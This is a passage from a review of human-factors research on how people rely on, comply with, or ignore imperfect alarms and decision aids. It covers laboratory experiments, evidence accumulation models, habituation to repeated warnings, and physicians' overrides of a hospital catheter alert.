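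Dixon and colleagues suggest three explanations. The many alerts may have distracted students from the tracking. False alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so they may have lowered students' trust in the whole system. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

Working out the permitted range before the alert would have been fairly sensible. The aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and nearly half of its alerts were false, so students could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues object that such preparation should have made responses faster, whereas these students were the slowest. Groups that could trust every alert had nothing to check, so students without an aid, who took 0.91 seconds, are a fairer comparison. That comparison also supports the objection.

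Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed this difficulty in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by showing a red or green cue before every picture, so every group had the same number of interruptions. Sixty students had two seconds per picture to look for the number 3 in a blurry grid of digits. After each answer, they learned whether they were right and gained or lost 10 points. In two groups, red cues were right 90 percent of the time, while green cues were right 75 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent in the other. In the other two groups, the rates for red and green were swapped.

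The accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how students responded to red ones, but students' use of green cues depended on how accurate the red cues were. Students gave green cues that were right 90 percent of the time no measurable weight when red cues were right only 75 percent of the time, but used them when red cues were right 95 percent of the time.

Rice and McCarley found the same asymmetry in 2011 and suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. That is plausible when an alarm system is silent most of the time, but Wiczorek and colleagues' students saw a cue and got feedback on every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people may be more afraid of misses, so that any doubt about the system makes them look for danger themselves.

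Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, appear to report the same experiment with more measures. Poor red cues affected students' criteria and response times after green cues, but did not significantly affect their reported confidence. The influence may therefore not have been deliberate, since students who had consciously decided that the green cues were unreliable should also have been less confident. However, with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on confidence.

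Not every experiment has found that false alarms do more harm than misses. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which false alarms hurt performance no more than misses did. The aid was right 95 percent of the time, so participants saw few errors of either kind, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students had up to 32 false alarms in 80 trials.

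Even when false alarms weaken reliance, people may be weighing probabilities. Someone who doesn't know the NPV can reasonably treat false alarms as a sign of a bad sensor, which probably misses things as well. This explanation hardly applies to Dixon and colleagues' students, who knew that their aid never missed a failure, or to Wiczorek and colleagues' students, who got feedback on 200 cued pictures. People can also judge the two probabilities separately. Participants in Berlin relied on green lights even though the red ones were very unreliable, but they had seen the system's error figures and had no evidence of their own.

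### People compared with an ideal user

Jason McCarley and colleagues have measured how much accuracy people lose by weighing an aid's answers badly. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether a speckled picture was mostly orange or mostly blue. The dominant colour made up only about 52 percent of the picture. Before each picture, an aid displayed its answer. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

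| How decisions were made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | about 84% |
| Participants with the aid | about 90% |
| Always following the aid | 93% |
| Ideal use of both | about 95% |

The aid helped, but participants scored three percentage points lower than they would have by copying its answer every time. An ideal user, who combined the aid's answer with their own judgement of the picture, would have scored two points higher than the aid alone.

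An ideal user moves their criterion towards the aid's answer by a definite amount. When both colours are equally common and both mistakes equally bad, the formula in *Online Supplement 1*, which accompanies a later paper by McCarley and colleagues, gives

shift = ln(PPV / (1 − PPV)) / d′

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity and the shift is in standard deviations. For an aid that is right 93 percent of the time, the logarithm is 2.59. Bartlett and McCarley's participants should have moved their criterion by an average of 1.19, but they moved it by only 0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other. They responded to the aid in the right direction, about half as much as they should have.

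The formula also predicts when such people will lose most. For a person with a d′ of 2, the best shift is only 0.2 with an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, but 1.6 with one that is right 96 percent of the time. If a harder task lowers d′ to 1, the best shift with the better aid doubles to 3.2. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. Performance was below the ideal in every condition, and fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. People evidently do not increase their dependence on an aid enough when they need it more.

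Bartlett and McCarley also tried to find out how participants made their decisions. Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. Participants may have shifted their criterion too little, so that they overruled the aid mainly when their own evidence was strong. Or they may have decided for themselves and then given way to the aid at random in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they were. Only under the first explanation would participants have been weighing the aid's judgment against their own evidence.

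Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first explanation because it described everyone in a similar way. To fit the second, they had to assume that participants deferred to the aid at rates spread evenly between never and always. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports two later experiments that used numerical readings as the evidence and varied the difficulty of the task. A mixture of the two strategies fitted best. People appeared to weigh the aid's answer against the readings on some trials and to accept it outright on others. If so, the same person does both within an hour, and it may be a mistake to classify people as either weighing evidence or obeying.

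The participants also ignored useful information. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, the aid's answer came with a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be right. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. They gained no more from the aid with these numbers than without them, even when they earned points for correct answers. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that the participants were saving effort. The Berlin participants did use the levels of a likelihood alarm, but those levels were marked with colours and words, and the experimenters had shown the participants how often each level was right.

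People come no closer to ideal use of an aid when tasks are more realistic. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that participants fell even further short of the ideal than in abstract tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people used an aid highly inefficiently when deciding whether two photographs showed the same person.

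### Paying for protection after an all-clear

These experiments recorded what people decided but not what they believed about each signal, whereas Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) recorded both in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*. Each of their 207 participants at the University of Arkansas started with $25 and would lose $20 if a black ball was drawn, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected earnings should therefore have paid when the chance of a black ball was above 5/20, or 25 percent.

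Before deciding, participants got a hint about the ball's color from a randomly chosen "gremlin". Honest gremlins always told the truth. "Black-swamp" gremlins always said black, which produced false alarms, and "white-swamp" gremlins always said white, which produced misses. Participants knew the share of black balls and how many gremlins of each kind there were, but not which gremlin had spoken. In a separate task, they estimated the chance of a black ball after each hint, with payments that rewarded honest estimates.

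If the group contains honest and black-swamp gremlins and the hint is "white", only an honest gremlin could have given it, so the ball is certainly white and paying $5 for protection is a waste. Yet 28 percent of participants paid, compared with 5 percent when all the gremlins were honest. The table gives averages for every kind of group. The stated chances are calculated from the average errors that Ugarov and colleagues report.

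| Hint | Possible errors | True chance of a black ball | Average stated chance | Paid for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | None | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| White | False alarms | 0% | 21% | 28% |
| White | Misses | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| White | Both | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Black | None | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Black | Misses | 100% | 62% | 86% |
| Black | False alarms | 51% | 67% | 81% |
| Black | Both | 54% | 56% | 88% |

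The choices make much more sense given what participants believed. After a black hint, the average stated chance ranged from 56 to 86 percent, always far above the 25 percent threshold, and participants paid at nearly the same high rate throughout. After a white hint, the stated chances were close to the threshold, and the share who paid rose and fell with them. The expected-value rule predicts roughly this pattern for people who have the wrong probabilities in mind.

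Individual choices mostly followed beliefs too. Ugarov and colleagues checked how often each person paid for protection at one stated chance but not at a higher one. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the median score was 0.93, and 35 percent of participants were fully consistent. About a quarter contradicted themselves several times and scored below 0.71.

The averages again hide differences between people. When the hint made the answer certain, 78 percent of the chances people stated were correct, and about half of the mistakes were answers of 100 percent when the correct answer was zero. The average of 21 percent after a white hint therefore probably reflects many people who were right and a minority who were badly wrong.

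Participants' explanations suggest a simple rule. When asked how they had decided, 70 of 206 mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. One wrote that the strategy was to "only buy protection if there was a white or black gremlin". This response is deliberate but poor, because the person notices that the source is unreliable but not which of its messages are. Not everyone had a rule, and another participant wrote only, "I trusted my instinct."

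Participants showed the same confusion in how much they offered to pay for a hint. When 10 percent of the balls are black, raising the false alarm rate by ten percentage points should reduce a hint's value by 45 cents, and raising the miss rate by the same amount should reduce it by 15 cents. When half the balls are black, the reductions should be 25 cents for false alarms and 75 cents for misses. Participants' offers fell by about the same amount for either kind of error, whatever the share of black balls. They seem to have considered how often the source was wrong but not how much each error would cost them.

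Even among choices with similar stated beliefs and the same true risk, participants were more likely to pay after a white hint when the group had a higher false alarm rate. Mistaken beliefs explain only part of this effect, since taking beliefs into account reduced it by only about two-fifths. Some of the rest may reflect careless estimates, because a person's answer in one task is an imperfect record of what they thought in another. Some may be unease about a source known to give false hints.

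In this experiment, the possibility of false alarms made people distrust an all-clear that could not be wrong, even though no alarm had interrupted or annoyed them and they had plenty of time to think. This result also bears on the dispute about reliance, because it shows that false alarms can weaken reliance through a mistake in reasoning alone.

The experiment may explain why compliance is more robust than reliance. Possible misses reduced participants' belief in a black hint from 86 to 62 percent, a larger change than false alarms made to their belief in a white one. But 62 percent was still well above the threshold, so they kept paying. When a missed danger is much worse than a needless response, operators can lose much of their trust in an alarm and still have reason to respond, whereas a small doubt about silence is enough to justify a check. Students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment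 lost the same number of points for either error, so this explanation fits them only if they personally considered misses worse.

### Drivers who did not use a warning

Drivers watching for road hazards have very good evidence of their own, and in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* they made almost no use of a warning sound. In the main experiment, 48 licensed drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key if they saw something that required an immediate response. Half the clips contained a hazard, and three beeps sounded in half the clips. The beeps or their absence correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80 percent of clips for one group, but in only 50 percent, no better than chance, for the other.

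Neither group detected hazards more accurately or faster with the beeps. The data were about 19 times more likely if the beeps had no effect on accuracy than if they had one, and the corresponding ratio for speed was about 12. But drivers did not ignore the beeps completely, since they answered sooner in clips without a hazard if the beeps had played.

Drivers were right to ignore the worthless beeps, and so were better calibrated than Meyer's students were with their useless light. Ignoring the better beeps did little harm to accuracy. The drivers were right about 93 percent of the time, and perfect use of an independent signal that is right 80 percent of the time would have raised this only to about 95 percent. They may have gained from ignoring both kinds of beeps and concentrating on the road.

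The drivers could perhaps have responded faster. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, every clip contained a hazard and the beeps never gave a false alarm. Drivers located hazards faster with the beeps, by about 400 milliseconds when the sound came half a second early. But they knew a hazard was coming and only had to decide whether it was on the left or right. Once false alarms were possible, a driver who reacted to the sound alone would often have been wrong.

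The result could therefore mean that drivers sensibly decided the sound was not worth using, or that they disliked false alarms in general. A harder task would help to separate these explanations. If the clips were dark or foggy, so that drivers were right only 70 percent of the time, the 80 percent signal would be better than their own judgement and the 50 percent signal would still be useless. Drivers who were weighing the evidence should then start to use the 80 percent signal but not the 50 percent one.

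### How far students and drivers resemble operators

Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators are highly trained and know their alarm systems well, but assume that the basic mechanisms are similar. This is plausible for the mistakes in reasoning, because running a power station doesn't make it obvious that a system with many false alarms may be very reliable when it is silent.

Training should matter more for operators' own judgement. A nurse who can see that a patient is talking and has a good colour often has better evidence than the monitor. The best shift in criterion is smaller for people with high sensitivity, so experienced staff who give an alarm little weight may be closer to the ideal than students who do the same. This holds only if the experienced staff have real expertise and time to look.

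Conditions in the experiments also differ from those in most workplaces. In most of these studies, faults or targets were present in half the trials, and participants usually learned at once whether they were right. Where danger is rare, most alarms are false, and an operator may wait years to learn whether it was right to trust a silent alarm. Students had less to lose than operators do. The drivers had real experience of spotting hazards, but they were pressing keys in front of a television with no risk of a crash. Most sessions lasted about an hour or less, too short to show how people respond to an alarm they have heard every day for years.

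## Eye movements, response times and brain activity

An operator who answers 90 percent of alarms may have judged that nearly all of them deserve an answer, or may answer from habit and miss a few while looking elsewhere. Because the response rate can't distinguish these cases, researchers also measure what happens before the response. Eye-tracking shows which information a person looks at and when. Response times show how long a decision takes and, with a suitable model, give some idea of why. Brain imaging shows how strongly the brain reacts to a warning the person has seen before. None of these measures records deliberation directly, since a person can look at a gauge while thinking about something else.

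### Where people look while the alarm is silent

In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 65 engineering students a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. The students had to keep a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and watch four engine gauges for failures. Sixteen failures occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks, and each disappeared after 10 seconds if the student did not reset the gauge.

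One group of 13 students watched the gauges without help. The other four groups had a red light that came on for 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 failures. The light never gave a false alarm (its PPV was 1), so students had no reason to doubt it when it came on and only had to decide how far to rely on it when it stayed off. The experimenters told them that the alarm was not perfectly reliable, but not how often it missed a failure, and gave them no feedback when they overlooked one.

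*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier conference paper by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on the same experiment, also reports how many of the alarm's misses the students caught.

| Failures the alarm signalled | Unsignalled failures per block | Share of these that students caught | Share of all failures caught | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
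| No alarm | 16 | 73% | 73% | 132 | 125 |
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 91% | 118 | 127 |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 92% | 136 | 127 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 93% | 145 | 128 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 96% | 138 | 130 |

The eye-tracker measured the share of time students spent looking at each task. Students with either of the two most reliable alarms looked at the gauges relatively little, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Those with the 75 percent alarm looked at them somewhat more, but also at a steady rate. Students with the least reliable alarm and those without an alarm looked at the gauges more with each block.

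This increase occurred only while the alarm was silent. When the red light was on, all the groups with an alarm spent slightly less time on the gauges as the experiment went on, whatever the alarm's reliability. Misses therefore changed reliance but had little effect on compliance, consistent with the expected-value rule. The one exception was that, by the end, students with the better alarms spent more time on the tracking task than the others did, even while the red light was on.

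Students with the least reliable alarm made up the extra looking time mainly by looking less at the tracking task. Their tracking got worse while everyone else's improved, but they had started with the smallest error of any group and finished level with the rest. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that these students concentrated on tracking until they discovered how much the alarm missed. With 13 students, the group may also have included some good trackers by chance, in which case part of the decline would be a return to normal.

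Students with better alarms caught a smaller share of the failures their alarm missed, but the differences were not statistically significant. Watching less closely was reasonable for students who had so few failures to find, although some researchers treat such a decline as complacency. The 13 students with the best alarm had only 39 unsignalled failures between them in half an hour and overlooked 19, while those with the worst alarm had 195 and overlooked 49.

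It is harder to say whether students with the least reliable alarm watched the gauges the right amount, because the tasks had no points from which to calculate the best division of attention. When their alarm was silent, checking the gauges could reveal only five failures per block, compared with 16 for students without an alarm, so a look was worth less than a third as much. Yet the two groups gave the gauges about the same share of their attention. Either the students with the alarm checked too much, like the people in Berlin who kept checking alarms that were nearly always false, or those without one checked too little. The second is quite possible, because they missed more than a quarter of all failures.

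Over-checking would fit the results of an earlier experiment with simulated drones that Onnasch and colleagues describe. Participants whose alarm was 60 percent reliable because it missed events looked at the task it supported more than people without an alarm did, but performed worse on it.

Students also had a fairly good idea of how reliable their alarm was. After the second block, the four groups estimated its reliability at 67, 72, 80 and 87 percent on average. Counting only the failures they noticed would have given about 75, 81, 92 and 97 percent, so students seem to have given extra weight to the misses they caught or remembered the warning that the alarm was imperfect. They may have used these estimates to decide how often to look. But catching a failure while the alarm was silent could also have strengthened a habit of glancing at the gauges, without any deliberate decision. Telling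 one group halfway through that the alarm had been repaired would help separate these explanations.

### Decisions as a race

Response times are easier to interpret with a model of how people reach a decision. Evidence accumulation models work like Zhang and colleagues' model of habit, but with evidence for each answer building up instead of preferences. The first answer to reach a limit, called the threshold, wins. (This threshold is an amount of evidence, unlike the response threshold, which is a PPV.) In the linear ballistic accumulator, a common version, the time for one answer is

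time = (threshold − starting point) / rate + t₀

where the rate is how fast evidence for that answer builds up, and t₀ is the time needed to take in the scene and press a key. The starting point and the rate vary randomly from one decision to the next, so the wrong answer sometimes wins. Researchers estimate these quantities by finding the values that best reproduce a person's errors and the whole spread of their response times.

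Suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft are in conflict, meaning that they will pass too close to each other. The aircraft are in conflict, and evidence for "conflict" builds up at 5 units per second while evidence for "no conflict" builds up at 4. If both start at zero and the threshold is 10, "conflict" reaches it first, after 2 seconds, not counting t₀. "No conflict" would take 2.5 seconds.

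If a computer then advises "conflict", the advice could add to the evidence for that answer, which researchers call excitation. If the rate for "conflict" rises from 5 to 6, the controller answers after 1.7 seconds instead of 2. The advice could also work by suppressing the other answer, which researchers call inhibition. If the rate for "no conflict" falls from 4 to 3, the controller still answers after 2 seconds but is less likely to make a mistake, because the wrong answer is further behind.

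If the computer wrongly advises "no conflict", inhibition lowers the rate for "conflict" from 5 to 4. Both answers then take 2.5 seconds, so the controller makes more mistakes and is slower even when right. Excitation of the wrong answer would also cause mistakes, but it would not delay the right answer.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested this model on 24 people who each made 2,400 such decisions over two days. Participants had eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. In half of the trials, they had advice that was right 90 percent of the time, and the researchers compared these trials with closely matched ones without advice.

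| | Correct | Average time of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matched trials, no advice | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matched trials, no advice | 89% | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice delayed their correct answers by almost half a second. Inhibition should produce this pattern, and the fitted model's estimates also supported it. The estimates of inhibition were 10 to 13 times as large as their uncertainty (the standard deviation of the estimate), while the estimates of excitation were only two to three times as large as theirs, and thresholds barely changed.

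Inhibition cannot produce a response by itself. It only slows one of the two competing responses, so the person still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach a threshold. Strong excitation could trigger a response to the advice alone, much like an automatic response to an alarm. The evidence for inhibition therefore suggests that participants were not simply obeying the advice.

People in the study by Strickland and colleagues may not have been deliberating about the advice. The researchers compare their result with the Stroop task, in which people have trouble naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. Readers cannot help this interference, and advice may likewise interfere with a person's judgement whether or not they choose to consider it. The model can show that people were using their own evidence, but not that they consciously decided how much weight to give the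 advice.

It is also not clear that participants used the advice rationally. They got about 92 percent of decisions right with it, but someone with the same eyesight and skill who combined both sources ideally would have got about 95 percent right. They therefore appear to have given the advice too little weight, like the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

But the experimenters penalised some mistakes more than others. A correct decision earned 1 point, rejecting good advice lost 1, and accepting bad advice lost 9. At the accuracy rates in the table, participants earned about 62 points per 100 decisions with the advice. If they had ignored it and stayed at 89 percent accuracy, they would have earned about 69. By this measure, they gave the advice too much weight. They lost only about 35 Australian cents per block of 600 decisions, and they knew only that accepting bad advice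 would lose them substantially more than rejecting good advice. Still, the same behaviour can count as underuse or overuse depending on how mistakes are penalised.

### When advice can trigger a response

How people use advice seems to depend on how good it is. In *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), participants did the same kind of task with an aid that was right either 75 or 95 percent of the time. They mostly treated the poorer aid's advice as they had in the first experiment, but with the better aid they also counted the advice directly as evidence for an answer. People who did this more said they trusted the aid more.

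A rational operator would make a similar change, because an aid that is right 95 percent of the time should have more influence. The change also brings the operator closer to responding to the advice alone. Rational use of a very reliable alarm and automatic obedience to it may therefore look much the same even in a detailed model of response times.

People may also change how they use advice when they have a second task. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged pairs of aircraft with and without advice. In some blocks, participants also had to press a different key whenever an aircraft had a particular call sign, which happened in a fifth of trials.

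The researchers report Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. A factor near 1 is therefore no evidence either way.

| Effect of the advice | Without the call-sign task | With the call-sign task |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition of the other answer | 1.0 | 547 |
| Excitation of the advised answer | 0.43 | 0.24 |

There was strong evidence of inhibition when people also had to watch for call signs, but almost no evidence for or against it when they did not. The evidence leaned slightly against excitation in both cases. However, there was fairly strong evidence that excitation was larger without the call-sign task (a Bayes factor of 15).

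Strickland and colleagues consider this a sensible adaptation. If advice pushed people quickly towards "conflict" or "no conflict", they might answer before noticing the call sign. The adjustment would be subtle, and it counts against the idea that a second task simply makes people obey. But the finding depends on the difference between two doubtful effects, and the analysis used a simplified version of the original model.

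In the reanalysis, thresholds were also lower in blocks with advice, whereas in the first experiment they hardly changed. People with advice apparently decided on less evidence. An operator who relies on an alarm in this way may respond sooner even though the alarm has not made the situation any clearer.

### How the brain and eyes react to repeated warnings

These experiments lasted a few hours at most, and the advice changed from trial to trial. But many warnings at work and at home are identical each time. People react less and less to something that repeats without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. The best-known studies of habituation to warnings come from Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and colleagues, who work on computer security.

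*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) reports an experiment in which people viewed security warnings repeatedly during functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with further ones. It fell much less when the warning changed its appearance each time, which the researchers call a polymorphic design. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements gave a similar result.

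*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) followed people for longer. Brain imaging and eye-tracking both showed their attention to the warnings declining over a five-day working week. Attention recovered only partly from one day to the next, so the decline accumulated. As before, changing the warning's appearance reduced the decline. In a three-week field experiment, people saw privacy permission warnings when they installed apps on their own mobile devices. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing appearance.

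A drop in brain activity at the second viewing of a warning comes too early to be a habit, which takes more repetitions to form. Habituation is a weaker reaction to the warning, while a habit is a particular learned action that the warning triggers. They often develop together, but either can occur alone. A nurse with no habit of pressing the silence button may hardly notice a familiar beep and do nothing. Another nurse may be startled by every beep and press the button each time before looking at the patient.

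Loss of attention and habit call for different remedies. A new colour or sound should bring back attention, but a person with a strong habit may press the same button anyway. Moving the button would interrupt the habit without making the message more noticeable. The field experiment measured both whether people looked at the warnings and whether they heeded them. Its results suggest that loss of attention was at least part of the problem, though changing the warnings' appearance may also have kept a habit from forming.

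People need to examine a familiar picture less because they remember most of it, so a drop in brain activity and eye movements at the second viewing doesn't necessarily mean that they have taken in less. The drop could partly reflect this recognition, which is harmless as long as the message stays the same. The danger is that people stop looking closely enough to notice when it changes.

Computer users also differ from control-room operators. A security warning interrupts something the user wants to do, such as installing an app, and most users have no training in judging it. Operators deal with alarms as part of their job, and colleagues or supervisors may ask about an unanswered alarm. Operators can also hear many alarms without looking, so a decline in eye movements may matter less. Habituation is very general, but its speed and its effect on responses could be quite different in a control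 room.

The remedy may not carry over either. If an alarm looked or sounded different each time, a trained operator could no longer recognise it at once and might lose seconds in responding to a true one.

### What a fast response can mean

In the race model, people can respond quickly for several reasons, although researchers often infer from a quick response that the person did not think. People may have a low threshold, so that they need little evidence. They may start close to one answer, as Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with a strong habit do. Or the evidence may build up quickly because the situation is clear to them, which Boag, Strickland and colleagues, in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, describe as efficient information processing.

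Suppose one operator has a threshold of 5 units of evidence and gains 5 units per second, while another has a threshold of 10 and gains 10 per second. Both decide in one second, but the first will generally make more mistakes. Researchers therefore need to look at errors as well as speed.

Practice can make people both faster and more accurate. In Strickland and colleagues' first experiment, the average time for a correct decision without advice fell from 2.22 seconds in the first session to 1.82 in the second. With advice, it fell from 2.61 to 1.95. Accuracy rose from 84 to 88 percent over the same period. Participants had probably learned what to look for, because they should have made more errors if they had merely stopped thinking about the aircraft.

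An experienced operator may recognise an alarm in much the same way. Someone who has heard a pump's low-pressure alarm hundreds of times knows which alarm it is within half a second, and may also know that it usually sounds when a certain valve closes. If the operator glances at the valve and dismisses the alarm, the whole response may take a second and still depend on whether the alarm is likely to be true. Physicians who dismiss an alert before they could have read it may likewise know it by its shape and position on the screen. But recognising an alarm is not enough to decide whether it is true this time, unless that kind of alarm is practically always false.

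Slow responses are just as ambiguous, because operators may be slow for reasons other than weighing probabilities. In the study by Getty and colleagues, participants may have answered some warnings late because they were finishing part of the tracking task. In the study by Strickland and colleagues, wrong advice slowed participants by interfering with the right answer.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, give a more detailed example. In each of two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI system in one block and from people in the other. In the first experiment, where the people were other participants, responses to the AI advice were 90 milliseconds slower, although participants agreed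 with both sources about equally often. In the second, where they were radiologists, the difference was 47 milliseconds.

Judging by response rates alone, people in the first experiment would therefore have seemed to treat the two sources alike. According to the fitted model, they gathered evidence at the same rate from both but had a higher threshold for AI advice, which van Maanen and colleagues interpret as greater caution. The evidence for this higher threshold was good in the first experiment but considerably weaker in the second, where one of the four comparisons showed the opposite pattern.

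In both X-ray experiments, the model they chose as the best fit let the threshold depend on whether the advice matched the X-ray. Participants could not know this until they had examined the X-ray, so a threshold set in advance could not depend on it. Strickland and colleagues ruled out such models for this reason. Some of the apparent caution in the X-ray experiments may therefore reflect something that happened while participants were examining the X-ray.

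van Maanen and colleagues also report that people were inclined to agree with advice before they had considered the evidence, especially when the advice was wrong. This inclination was at least five times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. It could be a habit of agreeing, but the advice was right in about 60 to 65 percent of trials, so starting closer to "agree" was also sensible. A head start in the race looks the same whether it comes from repetition or from knowing the odds.

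The models may not suit every response to an alarm, because they assume one continuous build-up of evidence. After hearing an alarm, an operator may finish a sentence, check a gauge and call a colleague before acting. Boag and colleagues report that the models still fit decisions averaging two to ten seconds, but advise researchers to look for other evidence that a long decision is a single process.

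Eye-tracking would strengthen the test suggested earlier, in which a familiar alarm names a different pump. An operator who merely recognises alarms quickly should slow down when the name changes. If the operator dismisses the alarm just as quickly, eye-tracking could show whether they never looked at the name or looked at it and pressed the button anyway.

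## Records of real alerts and the responses to them

Many workplaces automatically record alerts and what people did next, but few track where their staff look. These records cover trained people who dealt with the same alerts for months or years, with real patients or passengers at risk. The records don't include the operator's reasons, because a computer stores only the action and its time.

### A catheter alert in Singapore

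In March 2017, a hospital campus in Singapore introduced an alert about patients at risk of infection because they had had a urinary catheter for a long time. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Le Wang and colleagues studied physicians' responses to it until December 2018. Because the alert was new, the researchers could follow each physician from the first exposure.

The alert appeared whenever a physician opened such a patient's record. It showed a short guideline about catheters and infections, with a request to assess the patient. Physicians could stop the alert by ordering the catheter's removal or entering a reason for keeping it. If they clicked "dismiss", it came back the next time they opened the record.

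In all, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 alerts about 1,874 patients, and dismissed 91.2 percent of them.

| Response | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed in under 1 second | 8,750 | 13.2% |
| Dismissed in 1 to 2 seconds | 28,796 | 43.6% |
| Dismissed in 2 to 3 seconds | 10,344 | 15.7% |
| Dismissed after 3 seconds or more | 12,346 | 18.7% |
| Ordered removal or entered a reason | 5,813 | 8.8% |

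Physicians dismissed 72.5 percent of all alerts within three seconds. Their average handling time fell from 5.90 seconds for a physician's first alert to 2.43 seconds for the 60th. The guideline was 18 words long, which takes four or five seconds to read at a normal speed, so physicians typically spent long enough to read it at first but not later.

Wang and colleagues then used the equation described earlier to calculate each physician's habit strength before every alert, as a running average of the physician's past dismissals with more weight on recent ones. The researchers compared physicians with themselves over time and accounted for the ward, the patient's condition and how many alerts the physician had already seen.

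When habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the physician would dismiss the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher. For a physician who usually dismisses 91 percent of alerts, this means a rise to 94 or 95 percent. The odds of a dismissal within one second were 36 to 51 percent higher. The association held among physicians of every rank, from interns to senior specialists. The researchers concluded that habit is a key factor in dismissals and reinforces itself.

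### A habit or a settled decision

The share of dismissals that look automatic rises from 13 percent to 57 percent when the time cutoff is raised from one second to two. Most physicians took between one and three seconds, which is long enough to recognise a familiar message and see which patient it concerns.

Many physicians may also have already made up their minds. According to Wang and colleagues, a physician received an average of about eight alerts about the same patient. Suppose a physician thinks carefully about the first one, decides that the patient needs the catheter, and clicks the other seven away. The log would then look much as it does now, with very fast responses to seven in eight alerts, even though the physician had considered the matter properly.

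Dismissing the alert repeatedly may have been a considered choice, even though entering a reason once would have stopped it. Eight dismissals at 2.4 seconds each take only about 20 seconds, and entering a reason might take nearly as long. A physician who expected to open the record only once or twice more would save time by dismissing the alert.

The measure of habit strength doesn't establish whether physicians dismissed alerts out of habit, because anything that makes a physician dismiss several alerts in a row, such as a patient's clear need for a catheter, will make past dismissals predict the next one. The researchers accounted for how many alerts a physician had received about a patient, but not for what the physician had decided about that patient. They also got similar results when they replaced habit strength with the physician's past dismissal rate, which assumes nothing about habit.

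The fall in handling time is also weaker evidence than it seems. Physicians received an average of 57 alerts each, so many of them never reached their 60th, and those who did may have been quicker from the start. When Wang and colleagues compared each physician's alerts only with one another, the link between habit strength and speed was about half as strong as in a simple comparison of all alerts, and it was not significant at the 5 percent level.

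Physicians differed greatly in how often they dismissed the alert. Differences between individuals accounted for 72 percent of the variation in dismissals that the researchers could not otherwise explain, but only 16 percent of the variation in handling time. This resembles the extreme responding in Berlin. Physicians who dismissed every alert may have been the most habitual, but they contribute nothing to the main analysis of whether a stronger habit makes dismissal more likely, because their responses never varied.

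The same log could provide a better test, because a physician who sees the alert for a new patient has not yet decided anything about that patient's catheter. If physicians dismiss alerts quickly because they have already made that decision, they should slow down at each new patient and speed up again when the alert repeats. If they dismiss alerts out of habit, those with a long history of dismissals should be as fast with a new patient as with a repeat alert.

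Wang and colleagues claim only an association between habit and dismissal. They did not assess which patients still needed a catheter, so their data can't show whether the dismissals were good decisions. The 91 percent dismissal rate may also give the wrong impression. Each patient set off an average of 35 alerts, of which physicians dismissed 32 and answered three. If those answers were spread fairly evenly, most patients' catheters got a considered response at some point.

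### Whether physicians were right to override

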